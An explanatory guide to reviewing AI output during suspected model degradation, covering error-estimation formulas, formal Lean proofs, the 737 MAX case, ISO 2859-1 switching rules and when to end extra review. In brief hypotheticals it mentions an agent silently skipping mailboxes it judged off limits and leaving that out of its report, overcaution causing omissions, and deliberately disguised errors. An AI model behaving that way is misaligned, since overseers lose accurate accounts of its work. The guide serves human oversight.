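Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. In the case with 20 obvious and 20 hard errors, each reader finds 28, and on average 23.2 of these are the same. The formula gives 28 × 28 / 23.2, or about 33.8. Together the readers find an average of 32.8 different errors, so only about one seems to remain, when the actual average is 7.2. The obvious errors appear on both lists and make both readers look more thorough than they are. Errors that neither reader can recognise do not affect the formula. If Anna and Ben's report also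 contained five mistakes about Dutch law that neither could recognise, the estimate would still be 20.

*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found the same bias in software inspections. None of the models was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates were substantially too low. Few companies can spare four people for one document, and those that use two should treat the resulting estimate as a minimum. An estimate of four unseen errors is a good reason to read the report again, but an estimate near zero is only weak evidence that no errors remain.

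The estimate can also be too high. If Anna concentrates on figures and Ben on missing clauses, they may find only two errors in common, and the formula would then give 60. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because usually only one reviewer reports them. Both reviewers therefore need to look for the same kinds of error, and someone should remove the false alarms before comparing the lists.

### What review cannot do

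Review seldom reveals why the model changed. If a contract summary leaves out the termination clause, the cause could be overcaution, a shorter context window or a colleague's edit to the prompt, and the summary would look the same in each case. Reviewers can collect examples, but finding the cause takes separate tests.

Reading an agent's log does not reverse what the agent has done. If the agent emails one client's figures to another at 9:00, a reviewer who discovers this at 9:20 can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but the recipient has already received the figures.

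Some omissions don't show in anything the reviewer reads. Suppose an agent has to search 40 mailboxes for emails about a dispute, but skips two because it decides they are off limits. Its report lists 30 emails, all relevant, and a reviewer who opens every one will approve it. The agent's log might reveal the omission if it lists the mailboxes searched. Otherwise, only a new search would reveal it.

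A small sample also cannot rule out rare disasters. Suppose one output in 100,000 would wipe a customer database. At 1,000 outputs a week, this would happen about once every two years. A clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, which allows up to ten disasters a week. Even if reviewers never missed an error, they would have to read 300,000 outputs without finding one like this to lower the limit to one in 100,000. That is nearly six years of the company's output and 75,000 hours of reading. Tested backups, and a permission setting that stops the agent from deleting the database, would protect the company much sooner.

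Errors meant to pass inspection are harder to catch than accidental ones, so a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would overstate how often reviewers catch deliberate ones.

### Work that a machine can check completely

Mathematics has a form of checking without these gaps. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the fundamental rules of logic.

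A person spending five seconds on each line would need about 13 working years to read the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis once. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. Lean's own checker also processed all 175,187 files and rejected none.

The result is certain however the model behaved while writing the proof. If it had guessed, cut corners or tried to mislead, the checkers would have rejected the first step that did not follow, so nobody has to estimate an error rate or a catch rate.

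This certainty applies only to the exact statement in the Lean code, so people still have to check that the statement is the right one. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers wrote a separate file containing only that statement and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

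Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, explains how a statement can go wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as well-formed.

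A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more misleading than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of the papers sets out to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. In a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines.

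The checking programs can have faults too, and in 2026 AI tools found several in Lean's. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean users therefore run a proof through several checkers, hoping that a fault in one is not in the others. This is the same idea as a second reviewer, but programmers can do more to make the checkers independent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Breitner then used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, because the same fault is very unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers. Alpöge's proof passed both versions.

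Most office work cannot be checked like this, because nobody can define "a complete summary of this contract" precisely enough for a machine. Some narrow properties of software are precise enough, such as a program never sending a payment above a set limit. But even a precise statement can be the wrong one to prove. Someone could prove that the function that adds up unpaid invoices includes every one whose currency has an exchange rate. The proof would be valid, but the report would still leave out €60,000 worth of invoices in Swiss francs because the function had no exchange rate for them.

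### The Boeing 737 MAX

In one well-documented aviation case, an interim measure relied on people to catch a machine's errors until a fix was ready. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it.

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. It had had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric motor MCAS used and landed safely.

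Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for this situation to the flight manual. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) calls the order "interim action" and puts its cost at $85 per aircraft, for one hour of work. The instructions did not mention MCAS because the FAA had deleted the name from its draft. The FAA later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the order.

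According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA estimated in December that even with the new instructions, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, or about one every two years, unless the software was fixed. The estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

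That decision looks less strange given how small the fleet was. The forecast was for 4,800 aircraft, and by March 2019 there were only 387. If risk rises in proportion to the number of aircraft, the chance of a crash in the eight months before the expected fix was very roughly 3 per cent. But the estimate depended on pilots responding correctly 99 per cent of the time. If they had done so only 70 per cent of the time, the same calculation would give 30 times the risk, or about an even chance of a crash before July.

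On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The flight data suggest that the pilots switched off the motor, as the instructions required. But the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash they seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

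Boeing had tested how pilots would react, but under easier conditions. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, the simulator reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the pilots also faced a shaking control column and warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The House Transportation Committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots reacted too slowly to save the aircraft in a 2012 simulator test. A government inspector general later found that the FAA lacked measured data on pilots' reactions, HSToday reported.

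A company that relies on extra review can make the same mistakes. It may assume a catch rate without measuring it, or measure it with test errors that are easier to notice than real ones. It may tell reviewers to be careful without telling them what it suspects. It may also give the model more work while the review is in force, much as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

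The comparison fails in other ways. The FAA already knew by November 2018 that the software needed redesigning, while a company uses extra review because it does not know what is wrong. Most reviewers also have far more time. A pilot had to deal with the fault within seconds while the aircraft was descending, but a lawyer who doubts a summary can put it aside and ask a colleague. An error the lawyer misses may be expensive, but it will rarely kill anyone.

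The comparison is closer for agents that act on live systems while a person watches and is supposed to step in. That person may have only seconds to respond, among many other alerts, and may have to repair damage the agent has already done. The FAA eventually relied less on pilots' quick reactions. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the interim order and required new flight control software that compares both sensors and lets MCAS push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. According to the FAA (2022), Boeing also added a monitor that shuts down faulty commands from the flight computers, so surviving such a failure no longer depends on how fast the pilots react. Narrowing an agent's permissions likewise makes safety depend less on how fast the person watching reacts.

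## Ending the extra review

Before extra review begins, an organisation should decide how it will end. Otherwise tired reviewers may stop after one good week, which will probably occur by chance. In the company whose model writes 1,000 reports a week, staff read a random 250 and catch 70 per cent of the errors in them. On average, they find 3.5 errors a week at the usual error rate of 2 per cent and seven at 4 per cent. If they stop after the first week in which they find four or fewer, they have an 85 per cent chance of stopping within ten weeks even though the error rate is still 4 per cent.

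### What to write down on the first day

One page is enough. For this company it might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of research, with a named deputy |
| Review date | Six weeks after the start |
| Exit criterion if someone finds the cause | The fix works on the company's own tasks |
| Exit criteria if nobody does | Five acceptable weeks in a row; reviewers find at least 60% of the seeded errors in those weeks; two runs of the fixed test set match the baseline |
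| Results that lead to suspension | Five unacceptable weeks in total, or one error that does serious harm and that nobody can undo |

The owner of the extra review needs the authority to assign reviewers and stop the work, and should not gain from releasing the work quickly. On the review date, the owner ends the extra review, reduces it, extends it to a new date or moves the work to another model. If the owner does nothing, the extra review should continue for one more week while the decision passes to the owner's manager.

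### Three possible endings

When the vendor or the company finds the cause and fixes it, staff should rerun the same test set and the saved cases in which the model failed. A vendor's announcement is not enough to end the extra review, because the fix may not cover every model or product. Some of the saved failures were random, and even if nothing has been fixed, a task that fails half the time will pass three runs in a row one time in eight. Staff should therefore run the failed cases several times after the fix and, if they still can, several times before it, and compare the results. If the fix works, the company can start to reduce the review without waiting for five good weeks.

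In other cases the results return to the baseline and nobody knows why. The company then needs more evidence before it ends the extra review, because the problem could come back. It should record the cause as unknown rather than mark the problem as solved, and reduce the review more slowly than it would if it knew the cause.

If the results get worse, the owner suspends the model for that kind of work. It helps to agree in advance how bad the results can get before this happens, because people who have spent weeks on the review and have deadlines to meet could easily persuade themselves to wait for one more week of results.

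### The switching rules in ISO 2859-1

Manufacturers have formal rules for starting and ending stricter checks. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), or ISO 2859-1, is the international standard for accepting or rejecting whole batches based on a sample. It grew out of an American military standard, according to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026).

Under normal inspection, a batch passes if the sample contains no more than a set number of faulty items. Tightened inspection makes it harder for a batch to pass. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the conditions for switching:

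- Tightened inspection starts when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail.
- It ends when five batches in a row pass.
- If five batches in total fail under tightened inspection, inspection stops, and the buyer accepts no more batches until the producer has improved the process.

SQC Online does not specify which edition its chart follows. The current edition, the third, dates from January 2026. Its main changes concern a new option to skip some batches. Neither ISO nor *What is BS ISO 2859-1*, from the British standards body BSI, lists any change to these three rules, so they are probably still the same.

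To apply the rules, the company could treat each week's reports as a batch. It would accept the batch if reviewers noticed errors in at most seven of 250 randomly chosen reports, or at most six during extra review. (These limits are invented, and the standard has its own tables.) Staff also read many other reports during extra review, but only errors in the random 250 count towards the limit, so reading more does not make a batch more likely to fail.

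| Week | Errors noticed in 250 reports | Limit | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | Accepted | |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | Rejected | |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | Accepted | |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | Rejected | Second rejection within five weeks, so extra review starts |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | Rejected | First of the five rejections that would lead to suspension |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Accepted | |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | Accepted | |
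| 8 | 5 | 6 | Accepted | |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | Accepted | |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Accepted | Fifth acceptance in a row, so extra review can end |

If reviewers had noticed seven errors in week 10, the count would have restarted and extra review could not have ended before week 15. A company that has heard credible complaints can start extra review at once, without waiting for two bad weeks, and still use the five-week rule to decide when to end it.

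In weeks 6 to 10, reviewers noticed 20 errors in 1,250 reports. At a catch rate of 70 per cent, that suggests an error rate of about 2.3 per cent, and the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 3.3 per cent. This is good evidence against a rate of 4 per cent, but not against a small rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The estimate is also slightly too low because it leaves out week 5, the bad week just before this period. Including that week raises it to 2.6 per cent.

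With a limit of six, a model that is back at 2 per cent has roughly a 70 per cent chance of passing its first five weeks, while one still at 4 per cent has a 2 per cent chance. Under a stricter limit of four, a fully recovered model would have about a one-in-three chance of collecting five rejections before it passed five weeks in a row, and the company would then suspend it for no good reason.

### Where the rules do not fit AI work

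The standard assumes that the items in a batch are alike. Its final draft, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (available from iTeh Standards), defines a batch as something produced "under essentially the same conditions", but a week of AI work may include easy and difficult reports, two versions of a prompt and a few hours of trouble on the vendor's servers. The standard must also be applied separately to each production process. For AI, that would mean a separate count for each kind of work and each model version, so each count would cover fewer outputs. With 50 reports a week, reviewers would notice 0.7 errors on average at the old error rate and 1.4 at twice that rate, which is too small a difference to detect reliably in five weeks.

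Reviewer fatigue can also make a model seem to have recovered, because tired reviewers notice fewer errors. If their catch rate falls from 70 to 55 per cent, a model whose error rate is still 4 per cent has a 15 per cent chance of passing five weeks in a row, instead of 2 per cent. The exit criteria above therefore include a result for seeded errors.

A factory can keep a rejected batch in the warehouse while staff check every item, but an AI report may have gone to the client on the day the model wrote it. The company therefore has to either hold each week's reports until it has counted the errors, or review the delivered reports if it rejects that week's batch.

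According to iTeh Standards' draft, the standard also relies on the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected batches to make producers improve. A large AI vendor will hardly notice one customer rejecting a week of reports, so the customer can't count on an improvement after the fifth rejection and needs another way to do the work.

The standard sorts faults into classes by seriousness and sets a much lower limit for the worst, an approach that would work well here too. The company could allow up to six reports a week with ordinary errors but none with an invented figure in a client's valuation.

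### Reviews that lapse and rules that never end

Extra review can stop without anyone deciding to stop it. The owner changes jobs, a new template leaves out the second signature, or reviewers gradually return to their other work. The Dallas laboratory's suspended analyser similarly went back into use by mistake. The release software should therefore require the extra approval until the owner changes the setting. The owner should also compare planned with actual coverage every week. If staff read only 500 of the 840 planned reports, the review has already begun to lapse.

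The opposite failure is a temporary rule that stays because nobody ends it. For example, in November 2006, after British police had uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, the EU limited liquids in hand luggage to containers of 100 millilitres. It planned to lift the limit in April 2013, once airports had scanners that could detect such explosives. It then postponed the change, and most European airports still enforced the limit ten years later. Neglect wasn't the only cause, since the EU decided on each delay, but a measure that depends on a technical solution can outlast every date set for its end.

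In the company's case, raising coverage from 25 to 84 per cent costs about $11,800 a week, or roughly $610,000 a year. That may be worth paying permanently if errors are expensive enough, but the company should then approve it as a permanent cost and compare it with other ways to reduce errors, such as better automatic checks. After two extensions, the owner should have to justify the permanent cost or end the extra review.

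### Stepping down gradually

Reducing the extra review in stages limits the damage if the fault returns. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes a similar procedure at Recidiviz, a non-profit that makes software for prisons and probation services. Its tool writes up meetings between officers and the people they supervise. At first, the tool may handle only 20 meetings a week, and people check every write-up within two working days. The cap then rises to 50. People still check every write-up, and a second AI starts to check them too. In the next phase, the cap is 200 and people check 10 per cent of the write-ups, including all those the second AI has flagged. After that, there is no cap and people check a statistical sample.

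Recidiviz moves to the next phase only when serious and moderate error rates are both below set thresholds, which get stricter each time. A sustained rise in errors sends the tool back a phase. Recidiviz designed these steps for introducing a new tool, and Inagaki does not report how often it has had to go back a phase, but the same steps suit the end of extra review. However, a company should set the size of its random sample separately, because if flagged write-ups make up most of the 10 per cent, few of the remaining checks are random.

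The company with 1,000 reports a week could step down as follows.

| Coverage | Hours a week | Escaped errors if the error rate is 2% | Escaped errors if it returns to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 210 | 8 | 16.5 |
| 50% | 125 | 13 | 26 |
| 25% (usual level) | 62.5 | 16.5 | 33 |

Staff should reduce the checks on low-impact work first and keep reading every high-impact output until the last step. The random sample stays at 250 throughout so that the weekly counts remain comparable. Each step should last at least two weeks, because in April 2026 Claude Code worked normally for only six days between two faults. If a week fails, the company goes back one step.

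### What to keep afterwards

When extra review ends, the company should rerun its fixed test set and store the results, with the date and model version, as the new baseline. If the new results are worse than the old baseline, it should keep both. Otherwise a slow decline could go unnoticed, because each baseline would be only slightly worse than the last. The errors that reviewers found can become new test tasks and future seeded errors. The company should also keep the logs, as far as its confidentiality rules allow, in case the vendor explains the fault months later and the company needs to identify the affected work.

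Reviewers should keep checking a small random sample of the work that nobody checked before the episode, since the model could change again. A small sample mainly detects large changes. If reviewers do 50 checks a week and catch 70 per cent of errors, they would notice about seven errors in ten weeks at an error rate of 2 per cent and 14 at 4 per cent. If the company investigates when the number reaches 12, it has a 74 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 2 to 4 per cent after ten weeks, and about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the rate has stayed at 2 per cent.

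The new option in ISO 2859-1 lets a buyer inspect only two in five batches, chosen at random, after ten good ones. This is a poor way to save time on reviewing AI work. If a company did this with weekly batches, a fault that lasted less than a week, such as the four days of word limits in Claude Code, could have a 60 per cent chance of falling in a week that nobody checked. Reading a few outputs every week is safer.

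### When the vendor replaces the model first

Vendors retire models on a published schedule, as Soto Valero points out, so the suspect model may be withdrawn before anyone knows what was wrong with it. While it is still available, staff should run the fixed test set and the saved failed cases on it several times and keep the answers.

They then run the same tasks on the replacement model. If it makes the same unusual errors, the cause may be the company's own prompt or tools, or the product around the model. If the errors are gone, the old model is the more likely cause, but this isn't proof because the vendor may have changed its standing prompts or serving software at the same time.

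When the model is replaced, the weekly count has to start again because the earlier results come from a different model. If the replacement had arrived at the start of week 8 in the example, the two good weeks before it would not have counted, and extra review could have ended after week 12 at the earliest. The same applies when a vendor redirects an old model name to a new model without asking.

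If the vendor lets customers stay on the old version for a few months, the company gains time to test the new one. But it has to switch eventually, and if the replacement does at least as well on the fixed test set, there is little reason to stay with a model it already distrusts. After switching, it can close the search for the cause as unsolved. The company still needs to check the reports that the old model wrote during the suspect weeks.
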